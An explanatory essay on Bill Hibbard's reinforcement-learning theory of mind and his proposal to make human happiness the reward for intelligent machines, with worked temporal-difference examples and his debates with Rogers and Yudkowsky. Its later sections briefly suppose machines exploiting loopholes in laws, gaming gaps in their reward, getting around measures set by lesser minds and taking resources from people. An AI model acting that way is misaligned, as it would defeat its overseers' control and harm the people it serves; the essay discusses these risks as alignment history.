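# Bill Hibbard's reinforcement-learning theory of mind and the case for rewarding machines for human happiness

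## Hibbard, reinforcement learning and the question of machine goals

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial which behaviour brings the most reward over time. Animals learn this way, and engineers build programs that do too. In 2001 and 2002 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that minds in general learn their behaviour by reinforcement, and that emotions are the rewards that steer the learning. The people who build machines will choose the machines' rewards, and Hibbard concluded that the reward should be human happiness.

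### Hibbard and the writings of 2001 and 2002

Hibbard, born in 1948, came to the subject from computer graphics. In the 2015 interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser lists a first degree in mathematics and a master's and doctorate in computer sciences, all from the University of Wisconsin, followed by a career at its Space Science and Engineering Center. Hibbard was the principal author of Vis5D, Cave5D and VisAD, programs developed there that turn large scientific datasets into images. Hibbard also ran VisFiles, a column on visualisation in *Computer Graphics*, the magazine of the computer graphics society SIGGRAPH, for some years.

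Hibbard's interest in machine intelligence went back to a university course in 1969. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's keynote at SIGGRAPH's annual conference in July 2000 prompted him to write about it. According to the published text, *The Human Machine Merger* (Kurzweil, 2001), Kurzweil forecast that a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of a human brain by about 2020, and that machine thinking would overtake biological thinking in the 2020s or around 2030. The audience liked the talk so much that the organisers brought Kurzweil back the next day for another hour.

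Hibbard used that popularity as an excuse to devote a visualisation column to the subject. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, thought Kurzweil too optimistic about the date and expected intelligent machines "within about 100 years". The main reason for expecting them at all came from brain science. Injuries, brain scans and electrical stimulation all link particular mental behaviours to particular brain functions, and Hibbard argued that these links would be absurd coincidences if physical brains did not explain minds. Hibbard then reasoned that if minds have a physical explanation, people will eventually learn to build them. The first inference is stronger than the second, since a thing can have a physical explanation and still be very hard to make. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Hibbard recalled losing a bet, made in 1983, that a computer would beat the world Go champion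 by 2013. By then Hibbard generally deferred to Kurzweil's forecasts, though the theory of mind does not depend on which of them was right about the date.

Hibbard first set out the theory in five texts. The first was the three-page VisFiles column of February 2001, which he presented as the summary of a book draft that was already online. The version of that draft on his site, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), is dated 7 April 2001 and subtitled "Dawn of the Human-made Gods". Its title comes from Wagner's opera, in which the god Wotan creates free humans and so brings about the end of the gods. In April 2002 Hibbard presented a paper on consciousness and reinforcement learning at the conference Towards a Science of Consciousness. *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, a short conference paper from the same year, has the most compact statement of how the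 parts of the theory fit together. The academic publisher Kluwer published the book, also titled *Super-Intelligent Machines*, in October 2002. The publisher's announcement, which McCarty (2002) circulated in *new Kluwer books*, lists it at 236 pages and 115 dollars. The book has twenty chapters, up from sixteen in the draft, with new ones on the state of machine intelligence and on what Hibbard called brain engineering.

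Hibbard's column and draft were free online but the book was not, so the best-known criticism was based on the free texts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used a passage from the column as an example of a dangerous mistake. Yudkowsky (2006) explained the choice in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*. The editors of a forthcoming book had asked for quotations from named people, and Yudkowsky thought it unfair to hold anyone to a hasty email, so Yudkowsky read the online draft and then searched Hibbard's articles for a journal citation of the same ideas. The email describes the source as "a peer-reviewed AI journal", and Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* repeats that the journal was peer-reviewed.

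Hibbard's piece was a magazine column, as he said in its first sentence, where he also invited comments. The University of Utah's *Table of contents for issues of Computer Graphics* lists it between an article on emotional content in computer games and one on visual thinkers and Nobel Prizes. Readers should therefore expect compression and should not treat each phrase as a refereed specification. The mislabelling does not make the criticism unfair, though, because Hibbard, in a dated list of writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, describes the column as the text that "defines my basic position".

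Hibbard stopped writing his VisFiles column at the end of 2003. In his farewell column, *Goodbye*, he admitted that if he had followed his instincts, every column would have been about machine intelligence (Hibbard, 2003). He said he was changing fields because machine learning would replace graphics as the kind of software that used the most computing time, since "learning is the essence of intelligence".

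### How reinforcement learning works

At each moment, a learner, whether an animal or a program, is in some situation. When it acts, the situation changes and it receives a number, called the reward signal, which is high for good outcomes and low or negative for bad ones. Nobody shows the learner the right behaviour, so it has to try things to find out which lead to high rewards. It must therefore sometimes try behaviour that looks worse than what it already knows.

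Hibbard later used DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games as an example. The situation is the picture on the screen, the behaviour is a move of the controls, and the reward comes from the game's score. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that the program started with no knowledge of the games except that the goal was a high score. By playing, it learned to estimate the score to expect from each possible move on each screen.

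A learner that cared only for the next reward would play badly, because good moves often pay off later. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the sum of all the rewards to come, and counts later rewards for less. Write r_t for the reward that arrives t steps from now, and γ (gamma) for a number between 0 and 1. The sum is

r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + … = Σ γ^t·r_t

The expected return of a situation is the learner's prediction of this sum from that situation onwards. Textbooks call this prediction the situation's "value", but Hibbard uses "reinforcement value" and "emotional value" to mean the reward itself, or the thing that gives rise to it.

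The factor γ sets the discount rate, which is how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one. Suppose an animal can have one piece of food now or two pieces ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the two later pieces have a discounted value of 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, so taking one piece now is better. With γ = 0.99, they are worth about 1.8, so waiting is better. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, counts the discount rate among the basic parts of a mind and observes that people who attend only to present rewards are generally considered not very intelligent.

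The predictions themselves have to come from experience. One way to get them is to wait until all the rewards are in, add them up and compare the total with what the learner predicted. In a long life that is impractical. Richard Sutton's 1988 paper *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* set out a way to learn sooner: correct each prediction by the one that comes just after it. If V(s) is the prediction in situation s, r the reward that arrives on leaving it, and s′ the situation that follows, the rule is

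V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error. It is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction from the new situation, minus the previous prediction. If things turned out better than predicted, the error is positive and the old prediction goes up. If they turned out worse, it goes down. The step size α (alpha) sets how far the prediction moves each time. At α = 1 the new estimate completely replaces the old prediction, and near 0 the prediction hardly changes.

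In a simple example of the rule, a hungry animal sees a cue, waits a moment, and then gets food. The food brings a reward of 1, and nothing else brings any reward. Both predictions start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1 (no discounting). The trial ends with the food, so there is nothing left to predict after it.

On the first trial, the animal goes from the cue to the wait. No reward arrives and the prediction at the wait is still 0, so the error is 0 and the prediction at the cue stays at 0. When the food comes, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and half of it is added to the prediction at the wait, which becomes 0.5. On the second trial, the step from cue to wait produces an error of 0.5, because the prediction at the wait is now 0.5. Half of that error is added to the prediction at the cue, which rises to 0.25. When the food comes, the prediction at the wait rises by half of the remaining 0.5, to 0.75.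 The third trial follows the same steps.

| After trial | Prediction at the cue | Prediction at the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

With more trials, both numbers approach 1. Food never immediately follows the cue, but the cue comes to predict food almost as well as the wait does, because the prediction moves back one step per trial.

These numbers affect behaviour as soon as the animal has a choice. Suppose that at the cue it can stay or wander off, and wandering off never leads to food. After three trials, staying leads to a situation with a prediction of 0.875, and wandering off leads to one with a prediction of 0. An animal that mostly chooses the option with the higher prediction will mostly stay.

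### Rewards that come late

In this example, the rule passes some of the credit for the food back to an earlier moment. Working out which earlier behaviour deserves credit for a later reward is the problem of temporal credit assignment. Hibbard regarded it as the main difficulty in building any reinforcement learner. He said the problem arises because the reward may come long after the behaviour that caused it, and the learner may have done many other things in between.

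A longer delay alone slows learning a great deal. If there are ten waiting moments between the cue and the food instead of one, and everything else is the same, the prediction at the cue stays at exactly 0 for ten trials, because the effect of the food takes that long to travel back. It rises to about 0.0005 on the eleventh trial and takes 21 trials to reach 0.5, compared with three when the wait was short. For an animal that meets the cue once a day, that is the difference between three days and three weeks, and ten moments is still a short delay by the standards of ordinary life.

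Irregular delays harm learning more, because they break the chain along which the prediction travels. When the food always comes after ten moments, the seventh moment is always followed by the eighth, and the prediction can pass back from each moment to the one before. But if the food comes after two moments on one day and after fifty on another, while the animal scratches, turns and walks about, whatever came just before the food gets the largest share of the credit. If the animal had just turned left, one trial raises the prediction for "just turned left" from 0 to 0.5, although the turn had nothing to do with the food. Each later left turn with no food after it halves that number, so the mistake fades. But the learner needs many repetitions to separate causes from accidents, and in the meantime the behaviour that did bring the food may have got no credit at all. A chess player has the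 same difficulty on a larger scale, because a game lost on move forty may have gone wrong on move twelve.

According to Hibbard, animal brains have a mechanism that copes when the delay is short and predictable. He proposed that to handle long and unpredictable delays, a mind also needs a learned model of the world in which it can simulate events without waiting for them to happen.

### What decides a machine's goals

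The update rule doesn't refer to food and works on any number supplied as r. If the 1 had come for a won game or a company's profit, the same arithmetic would have raised the predictions for the situations that lead there, and the learner would have behaved accordingly. Hibbard (2006) made this central to his approach in *Reply to AIRisk*, an answer to Yudkowsky's criticism. He argued that reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives, which come from the reward, from its means of achieving them, which come from learning. On that view, a designer who sets the reward determines the machine's goal, however clever the machine becomes.

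The small example also gives a reason for doubt. The animal chooses whether to stay at the cue before the food comes, so it acts on stored predictions from past food, and these can differ from the actual reward. Suppose that on the fourth trial the food fails to arrive. The prediction at the wait drops from 0.875 to about 0.44, but the prediction at the cue rises from 0.5 to about 0.69, because the rule updates it before the food fails to arrive. With two situations and steady repetition, the error soon corrects itself. A machine that has learned from a limited set of experiences and then meets a world unlike them may not get the repetitions it needs to correct its predictions.

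If the reward determines the goals of a machine that learns its behaviour, then the designer's main task is to choose a good reward, and Hibbard's proposal addressed the right problem. But if those goals depend heavily on how the machine generalises from the rewards it happened to receive, a designer could choose the right reward and still get a machine with the wrong goals.

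## What a mind consists of in Hibbard's model

A designer's control over a machine through its reward depends on what else the machine's mind contains. In Hibbard's model, a mind starts with a few innate values, such as liking food and disliking pain. It learns from experience which behaviours serve those values, and builds a model of the world that it can use to try out behaviours before acting. A discount rate sets how far ahead it looks. It also learns to value new things because they lead to the things it valued from the start.

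Hibbard's 2001 book draft has a chapter on brain science, with separate sections on learning and emotions. The published book has a chapter devoted to neuroscience. He also described the model in a series of short papers between 2001 and 2008, changing it over time. He added consciousness in 2002 as the theory's most distinctive part, but by 2005 he no longer listed it as a component.

### Emotions as rewards

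In his 2001 magazine column, Hibbard wrote that learning needs a set of values, "called emotions in humans", which reinforce behaviour positively or negatively. His examples for animals were eating, reproduction, and avoiding pain and danger. In 2002 he listed food, warmth, reproduction and avoiding danger as the objects of innate human emotions.

Hibbard defined emotions by how they change a creature's later behaviour, whereas in everyday speech an emotion is something a person feels, usually about something. When a child is afraid of a dog, the fear in Hibbard's sense is whatever makes the child less likely to repeat the behaviour that led to the dog. Hunger, pain and a liking for warmth also change later behaviour, so they count as emotions too, though few people would call a liking for warmth one. By this definition, the game score is an emotion of the Atari program that learns from it,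 even if the program feels nothing.

In an October 2002 email, Hibbard said he took this use of the word from Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate in medicine, who had both turned to studying the brain. He said both believed that emotions are essential for intelligence because they reinforce or select intelligent behaviour. He admitted that the word was overloaded and that other neuroscientists used it differently.

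Under this definition, a reinforcement learner almost trivially needs emotions, because something has to supply the reward. The more substantive claim, which could be false, is that minds learn their behaviour by reinforcement. The definition also omits much of what emotions do. Anger, for example, affects what a person does before there is anything to learn from. Hibbard allowed for this in *Why Are We Conscious?* (2002), a poster for the April conference on consciousness, where he wrote that emotions exist to motivate behaviour and that in humans this "primarily" means reinforcing learning.

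Hibbard later used the word "emotions" more narrowly. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he called the general category "reinforcement values" and reserved "emotions" for states such as liking, anger, gratitude, sympathy, guilt and shame. He counted these among the social values that humans evolved because cooperation benefits individuals. He also listed xenophobia as a social value, but noted that bonobos show much less xenophobic violence than other chimpanzees and inferred that a social species can do without it. If so, closely related minds can have different innate values, and a designer might have some freedom in choosing them.

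A mind develops values beyond those it started with. Hibbard wrote that students learn new emotions derived from their innate ones, and learn to balance them. The poster describes a mechanism that could produce derived values, although Hibbard introduced it to explain how animals learn sequences of actions. The learner works backwards through the sequence and uses the predicted reward of one action as the reward for the action before it. In the earlier example of the hungry animal, the prediction at the cue rose to 0.5 after three trials. If the animal then finds that pressing a lever brings on the cue, the cue can reward the lever press even though it isn't food, much as money rewards people.

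A derived value of this kind is a learned prediction, so it should fade if the thing valued stops leading to anything the mind values innately. Hibbard gave the example of a machine rewarded for human happiness, which would come to value accurate simulations because they help it make people happy. He thought that such a value would stay subordinate to the innate one and would therefore be safe.

### Consciousness as a simulator

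In the 2001 column, Hibbard gave consciousness no role in learning. He was interested in how conscious machines would become, which he measured by the number of people a mind could know. The April 2002 poster was the first of these texts in which he explained what consciousness is for. He argued that it is a simulator with a memory, and that it evolved to solve the temporal credit assignment problem.

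Hibbard argued that every complex organism needs to connect its behaviour with rewards that come later. He thought animal brains use a version of Sutton's update rule when the delay is short and predictable. A brain that can also go through events in thought can place events that are far apart close together and at even intervals, so that the same rule can link them. Such a brain learns more from the same experience, which helps the animal survive and reproduce. Hibbard concluded that consciousness evolved because of this advantage.

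Suppose someone eats unfamiliar berries at noon, walks for hours, drinks from a stream and falls ill at night after lying down to sleep. A learner that attributes the illness to the most recent behaviour would learn to avoid lying down. A person who remembers the berries while feeling ill experiences the memory and the illness together, and so can link them. The same person could remember the stream instead and learn to avoid good water. Replay makes it possible to link distant events, but the mind needs some idea of what causes what in order to replay the right ones. The simulator is therefore limited by the quality of the mind's model of the world.

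The simulator in Hibbard's model lets a brain process experiences that are not occurring. It can attach to perception and action, and it detaches from them when a person dreams, remembers or imagines. While attached, it fills in details that the senses do not supply, which would explain some illusions and false memories. The simulator controls when it attaches, although a strong perception can override it, as when pain interrupts a daydream.

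Minds differ in how much their simulations contain. Hibbard noted that very few animals recognise themselves in a mirror. He also noted some evidence that chimpanzees model what others know, but he thought that even they do not model what they will do tomorrow. A rich enough simulation includes models of other people's simulations, which led Hibbard to the old question of whether two people see the same red. A person simulates their own red from seeing it, but someone else's from what that person says. Hibbard held that there is no basis for comparing the two unless some future technology connects brains directly.

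Hibbard found support for the theory in Jeffrey Gray's evidence that the brain constantly compares what it perceives with what it predicted and turns conscious attention to mismatches. Hibbard pointed out that there is something to learn from these mismatches. People also attend to an unfamiliar skill, such as driving, until they have learned it. He found further support in Douglas Watt's argument that emotion is central to consciousness. If emotions are rewards, this suggests that consciousness serves reinforcement learning. Hibbard also drew on the theory that feedback loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, bind the contents of different brain areas into one conscious focus. A simulator of varied situations would need some binding of this kind.

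All of this fits the theory, but it also fits others. A brain might direct consciousness to surprises because they require an immediate decision, whether or not it learns from them. The evolutionary argument gives a good reason for a brain to simulate events, but it does not show that the simulation has to be conscious, since a brain might gain the same advantage from unconscious replays. Hibbard did not try to resolve this, and ended the poster by leaving the relation between subjective experience and the world to each person's judgement.

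### The chess player's imagined game

Hibbard used chess to illustrate the simulator. He wrote that when people think about a chess game or a problem in their lives, they simulate events and use the simulations to learn how to behave in the real events.

Suppose a player can capture a pawn or make a quiet move. The capture opens a line for the opponent's rook and eventually loses the game. A loss gives a reward of −1, nothing else gives a reward, the step size α is 0.5, and rewards are not discounted. If the player learns only from finished games, and the position after the capture is the first of twenty on the way to the loss, it takes 39 lost games for the prediction for the capture to fall to −0.5. Even that assumes the same twenty positions come up every time, which does not happen in real chess.

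Now suppose the player thinks the line through before moving, imagining the capture, then the rook breaking through, then checkmate. Only two positions now come before the loss, and they follow each other within seconds.

| After imagining the line | Prediction after the capture | Prediction once the rook breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0 | −0.5 |
| Twice | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Three times | −0.5 | −0.875 |

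The prediction for the quiet move is still 0, so the player leaves the pawn alone. Three rehearsals have had the same effect as 39 defeats. The second advantage Hibbard gave for simulation, besides the shorter delays, is that a player can explore many lines of play without playing each one.

An imagined line that is wrong can teach the player the wrong lesson. If the player overlooked that one of their own bishops guards the square the rook needs, they have learned to avoid a good capture. Imagining the same line again strengthens the mistake. Only a better model of the position, or a real game in which the player takes the pawn, can correct it.

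In a later symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard described another way that thinking ahead helps a player learn. A plan includes an account of what causes what. For example, a player might trade queens because an extra pawn should then decide the game. If the opponent wins the pawn back, the player knows which step of the plan failed and doesn't have to blame every move. Hibbard wrote that chess players and mathematicians both learn this way from the successes and failures of their plans. Plans that work become fast, unconscious responses, which can then be used in further plans.

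Hibbard contrasted this with most chess programs of the time, which chose a move by searching a tree of possible futures, scoring the positions at the ends, and working back, assuming each side would choose its best move. He called this pure planning. He wrote that people plan too, but in 2005 he thought they learned from the results better than any program did.

### Rogers's objections

On 22 October 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel posted a four-point summary of Hibbard's new book to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman intelligence and its consequences. The first point was that intelligent behaviour cannot be programmed and has to be learned. James Rogers, a list member who had read only the summary, replied within hours and called this nonsensical. Rogers thought it confused intelligence with knowledge. He argued that a machine must already be intelligent to learn anything, so intelligence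 has to be part of its design.

Hibbard agreed that it would be nonsense to say intelligence is learned, but said his claim was that intelligent behaviours are learned. Rogers had also objected that people obviously can program intelligent behaviour. Hibbard conceded that "cannot" was perhaps too absolute, but maintained that his claim was true in practice. He thought programming such behaviour was only slightly less absurd than John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

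Hibbard's distinction answers the charge of confusion, but Rogers had noticed a real omission. Before it can learn anything, a learner needs at least a learning algorithm and some tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. The summary left out both, and readers cannot tell from it how much of a mind's intelligence comes from its design and how much from what it learns.

Hibbard and Rogers were closer on emotions. Rogers described emotions as internal biases that generate default goals, and thought they exist in animals mainly to get learning started in newborns. In Hibbard's model, they keep reinforcing behaviour throughout life. Rogers agreed that steering a learning machine by something external, such as human happiness, would be smarter than giving it animal emotions.

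Rogers also complained that the summary was full of "suitcase terms", words that hold too many meanings for a rigorous discussion. Hibbard replied that the summary's essential property of consciousness, the ability to process experiences that are not occurring, was "pretty rigorous". He wrote that the simplest brains can process events only as they happen, and that at some point in evolution brains "break free of 'now'". He added that temporal credit assignment is a well-known and rigorous problem, and that every known effective solution for long and unpredictable delays requires a simulation model of the world.

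Hibbard was right about temporal credit assignment, which has an exact mathematical form. His definition of consciousness is clear but very broad. It would include a chess program that searches future positions, because the program processes events that are not occurring, yet few people would call it conscious. In the summary, Hibbard tried to distinguish consciousness from a simple simulator, such as a weather model, by describing consciousness as many agile, interacting threads, but he did not say what kind of interaction makes the difference.

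Hibbard and Rogers also disagreed about levels of consciousness. Hibbard expected machines to reach a higher level because they would know billions of people well, while humans can know about 200. Rogers objected that city dwellers would then be more conscious than people in the country. Hibbard answered that the level depends on how many other minds a mind can model in detail, and that no human brain can model billions, whether its owner lives in the city or the country.

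### How a mind learns its model of the world

Much of this theory depends on the simulation model, but in 2002 Hibbard said little about where the model comes from. In the 2004 paper, he proposed that a mind also learns the model by reinforcement, with prediction accuracy as the reward.

Hibbard suggested that brains may learn three-dimensional vision by trying to predict how the view shifts when a person turns their head. A brain predicts this shift better if it represents where things are in space, independently of where the person is looking. It can predict changes over longer periods better if it divides the scene into objects, sorts them into classes, and learns how each class behaves. A child who has learned that dogs move by themselves and chairs do not can better predict what will happen in a room, and the child can learn this without being rewarded with food or praise.

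A mind can predict well and still be wrong about causes. Someone who has often seen a barometer fall before a storm can predict storms from it, yet wrongly think that pushing the needle down would cause one. Hibbard's design partly remedies this because some of its predictions are about the results of the brain's own actions. If that person pushes the needle down and no storm comes, they learn that moving the needle doesn't cause storms, which they could not have learned by watching alone.

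Hibbard then extended the idea to the whole mind, proposing that the brain consists of many interacting learning processes, each with its own inputs, internal representation, outputs and reward. He compared this with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of agents that think in different ways. Some processes are rewarded for accurate prediction and others for meeting physical needs. Short-term predictions feed into longer-term ones, and the predictions help the processes that produce actions work out what caused their rewards. One process can also shape the reward of another. For example, a process that learns to recognise faces might detect the smiles that reward another process.

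The 2004 paper also filled the gap that Rogers had pointed out, although Hibbard did not present it as an answer to him. Following the AI researcher Eric Baum, Hibbard wrote that evolution had equipped human brains with prior biases about the nature of the world, which make learning more efficient. In an artificial brain, the biases would come from the branches of AI research. Vision researchers would limit how a process could turn raw images into a map of space. A process that learns language might need a built-in grammar of the kind that some linguists think children have. Learning would still produce the behaviour, but it would start from these built-in biases.

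In this design, reason is part of the simulation model, and planning is one use of that model. In 2008 Hibbard explained the model's benefit by comparing it with genetic evolution, which he also saw as learning by reinforcement, with the number of copies of a gene as the reward. But evolution works by pure trial and error, and when a mutation fails, nothing in the process shows why. A person whose new idea fails can use a model of the world to estimate what went wrong and change only that.

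In the 2004 account, language represents the simulation model, and minds use it to exchange parts of their models. A child who hears that the stove is hot gains a piece of a parent's model without being burned. Hibbard expected language to be especially hard to build, because it represents most of the model and must therefore connect with details in most other processes. He also thought that most of the reinforcement for learning language must come from other people, acting as teachers. He did not think language could replace experience, and he mentioned the common view that people learn better by trial and error than from books.

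Hibbard's 2004 design gave consciousness a smaller role than his 2002 poster had. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had observed that people are conscious only of sensory material, such as shapes and the sounds of words, while thinking itself is unconscious. Sentences, for example, usually come to mind already formed. Hibbard agreed and wrote that consciousness only observes and does not make decisions or solve puzzles. Unconscious processes now decided when the simulator attached to the world, which the simulator itself had controlled in the 2002 version. A chess player is therefore conscious of the imagined board but not of the process that proposes the moves.

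Hibbard kept the idea of the simulator. He argued that if consciousness is the brain's main simulator, it makes sense for it to work with low-level sensory material, since that allows the greatest variety of simulations. In his account, the conscious level also learns differently, memorising things quickly without repeated reinforcement, so an artificial brain would need processes for remembering as well as for reinforcement learning. The learning machines of the time could match people only in narrow areas, and Hibbard suggested that the right combination of the two kinds of process might be the key to more general ability.

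### The components of 2005 and 2008

In 2005 Hibbard set out the model as a numbered list. A mind consists mainly of interacting reinforcement learning processes, and each process has five parts:

1. a reward that motivates the learning of behaviour
2. inputs from the senses and from other processes
3. outputs to the world and to other processes
4. an algorithm for learning behaviour, which includes a simulation model
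5. a discount rate for predicted future rewards.

The main novelty was that each process could have its own discount rate. Hibbard wrote that in humans the limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain, responds to immediate threats and rewards, while the prefrontal cortex considers long-term consequences. In the earlier choice between one piece of food now and two pieces later, a process with γ = 0.9 favours eating now and a process with γ = 0.99 favours waiting. A mind with both processes wants both to eat now and to wait, as people do, but the five parts do not include a rule for settling the conflict.

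Hibbard applied this to what he called the paradox of hedonism, which he took from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. According to the paradox, people who strive for immediate pleasure do not find happiness, while those with a purpose beyond their own pleasure do. Hibbard blamed the failure on a discount rate that gives too much weight to the short term and an inaccurate model of what brings long-term happiness. Patience corrects only the discount rate, so someone can save for twenty years to buy a house by the sea and still be lonely in it.

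Hibbard did not regard quick reactions as a defect, because many threats and opportunities leave no time to plan, which favours learned responses that are fast even if they are sometimes wrong. He also thought that some human mental processes are highly specialised. In the Wason selection test, a logic puzzle, most people fail when the wording is abstract but succeed when it concerns a social obligation. Hibbard took this as a sign that people have mental processes dedicated to cooperation, and especially to detecting cheats.

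Hibbard's 2008 list is shorter because he was describing a whole brain rather than one process within it. He left out the inputs and outputs and listed the simulation model separately.

| Year | Rewards | Model of the world | Consciousness | Short and long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Innate values, called emotions | Learned algorithms that predict the future | No role in learning | Predictions of future happiness can serve as values |
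| 2002 | Innate emotions and others derived from them | A simulator for temporal credit assignment | Is the simulator | The simulator helps to balance the two |
| 2004 | A separate reward for each process | Learned, with accuracy of prediction as the reward | A sensory simulator that observes | A setting of the learning algorithm |
| 2005 | One of five parts of each process | Belongs to the learning algorithm | Not a listed part | A discount rate for each process |
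| 2008 | One of four parts of a brain | One of the four parts | Not a listed part | A discount rate, one of the four parts |

Hibbard's later lists omit consciousness, but this changes his model little, since a simulation can help a mind learn whether or not anything is conscious of it. A less obvious change, in the role of accurate simulation, matters more for the choice of a machine's reward. In 2002 Hibbard treated accuracy as a derived value, which a machine would pursue because it served human happiness. From 2004 on, he made it a reward in its own right for the processes that learn the simulation model. This gives the machine a second motive that does not come from human happiness, and Hibbard saw that such a machine might take resources from people to predict better. He therefore added the condition that a machine should add computing resources only when its own simulations indicate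 that the gain in accuracy will bring a net increase in human happiness.

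## Why choosing the reward looked like the whole answer

Under that condition, human happiness outranks everything else the machine values. Hibbard thought designers could arrange this by choosing the right reward, a view he based on his theory of mind. A slide from one of his talks, *Super-intelligent Machines Must Love All Humans*, outlines the argument in a few lines: learning is essential to intelligence, values guide learning, and so machines need "Not laws, but emotions". His longer texts fill in the missing steps.

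### From learned behaviour to chosen motives

Put together from Hibbard's writings between 2001 and 2008, the argument runs as follows:

1. The world is too complex for anyone to write down intelligent behaviour as a set of rules, so a mind has to learn it.
2. Learning needs a reward signal that marks some outcomes as good and others as bad.
3. Planning, reasoning and more specific goals develop because they help the mind to get more reward.
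4. Natural selection gave animals largely selfish innate values, but the designer of a machine can choose different ones.
5. A machine acquires further values only because they serve its innate values, so the innate values stay in charge.
6. Whoever chooses the innate values therefore chooses the machine's motives.

Hibbard defended several of these steps in May 2003, in an email argument about the Singularity Institute's guidelines for "Friendly AI", meaning machines that remain good for people however intelligent they become. Under the guidelines, designers would make a machine safe partly by shaping how it reasons about its own goals. Hibbard objected to this in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He argued that reasoning had evolved to serve learning, so designers should make a machine's reasoning accurate and rely on its values for safety.

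Durant, another participant, suggested that a machine would be safer if it understood why its values were right, because it could then reconstruct them if they became corrupted. Hibbard replied on 16 May that "values can only be derived from other values". A machine that compares two sets of values has to compare their consequences, and it needs some value to judge those consequences by. Its justifications must therefore eventually rest on a value it did not derive.

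This is a good argument that some value has to come first, but it doesn't show that the first value settles the later ones, because a mind derives those partly from its beliefs about the world. Two parents who care only about their children's health can disagree about a vaccine. Hibbard accepted part of this. He expected machines to design other machines, perhaps with slightly different values, and agreed that nobody could absolutely guarantee that the changing values would still serve people's interests.

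In Hibbard's view, machines differed from people because designers could choose their innate values. In *FAI and SSSM*, part of a December 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that his ideas about human selfishness and altruism came largely from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In his 2005 paper, Hibbard added that people have had to accept the nature evolution gave them, and mentioned that some communist societies had failed to create a "new man".

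Hibbard also did not think that a benevolent reward would make a machine less capable. On 26 May 2003 he wrote that values and intelligence are independent. Extra intelligence is useless in noughts and crosses, which a fixed procedure can play perfectly, but no fixed procedure can make everyone as happy as possible. He admitted that people could not follow or predict such a machine's detailed thoughts. They could predict only that it would try to satisfy its values, so he wanted to control those values.

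### The case against laws

The best-known alternative came from a 1942 story in which Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people, unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the first two.

Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and sometimes conflict, so somebody has to judge what they require. Suppose a surgical robot has a patient with a gangrenous leg. Amputating the leg injures the patient, and leaving it lets the patient come to harm, so the first law forbids both. A programmer could add an exception for surgery, then another for patients who refuse it, then another for patients too feverish to know what they are refusing. Hibbard compared robot laws with expert systems, which try to reproduce a specialist's skill with a fixed set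 of rules. He thought both failed because the real world is too complex for any fixed set of rules.

He then asked who would judge the cases. If the machines judge their own, the laws are no safeguard. If people judge, the cases will be too complex for them, because the machines will be far more intelligent. Hibbard also pointed out that legal judgement is itself an intelligent behaviour. According to his theory, a mind learns such behaviour by reinforcement, so a machine would interpret its laws according to its rewards, which the designer would still have to choose.

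In the 2001 column, Hibbard worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In 2008 he quoted Kurzweil's view that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard's answer was to design minds that don't want to get around them, just as loving parents have no reason to look for loopholes in child-protection law.

This is a convincing case against relying on laws alone, but a less convincing one against combining them with rewards, since a rule can be useful even if it doesn't cover every case. Rewarding a machine for human happiness also moves the ambiguity into the reward, because a designer needs a procedure to decide who counts as human and what counts as happy. A machine trained to maximize its reward could look for gaps in that procedure, much as the lawyer looks for gaps in a statute.

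Hibbard's dislike of laws also influenced his choice of theory. In *Two draft papers*, an email to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006) gave two reasons for taking reinforcement learning as his model of the brain. It was open-ended enough to allow for what he did not know about brains, and it suggested a way of protecting people that differed from Asimov's. Because Hibbard chose the theory partly with such a proposal in mind, the proposal can't count as independent support for it. Support has to come from evidence about brains and learning machines.

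### Why human happiness

A designer who can choose the reward still has to decide what is good for people. Hibbard wanted people to decide this for themselves. In 2002 he compared his proposal with democracy, which trusts people to be the best judges of their own interests. In 2005 he considered a complex formula for well-being and rejected it, because happiness lets each person express their own well-being and so does more for freedom. A machine following a formula that gave great weight to a long life, for example, would try to keep mountaineers at home. If the machine's reward depended on the mountaineers' happiness, it would have to learn what climbing means to them.

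The comparison with democracy is imperfect because smiles show how people feel, which can differ from what they would choose in a vote. Many patients, for example, want to hear a diagnosis that will make them miserable. Hibbard reduced this gap in 2005 by asking machines to value long-term life satisfaction, which is closer to a considered judgement. He had been less consistent in 2001, when he suggested that predictions of people's health and wealth could also serve as rewards, because those measures would have put someone else's idea of a good life back into the machine. By 2004 he wanted human happiness to be the only value that reinforced a machine's behaviour in the world.

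Hibbard also had a practical reason for choosing human happiness, which was that a machine needs a reward before it understands language. He answered the objection that machines should have universal altruism instead by saying that people can define such a value only in words, and that words mean nothing to a mind until it has connected them with experience. A machine can't reason intelligently about horses, for instance, unless it connects the word with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. But he thought current or near-future programs could recognise emotions in faces, voices and body language, so a machine could have human happiness as its reward from the start.

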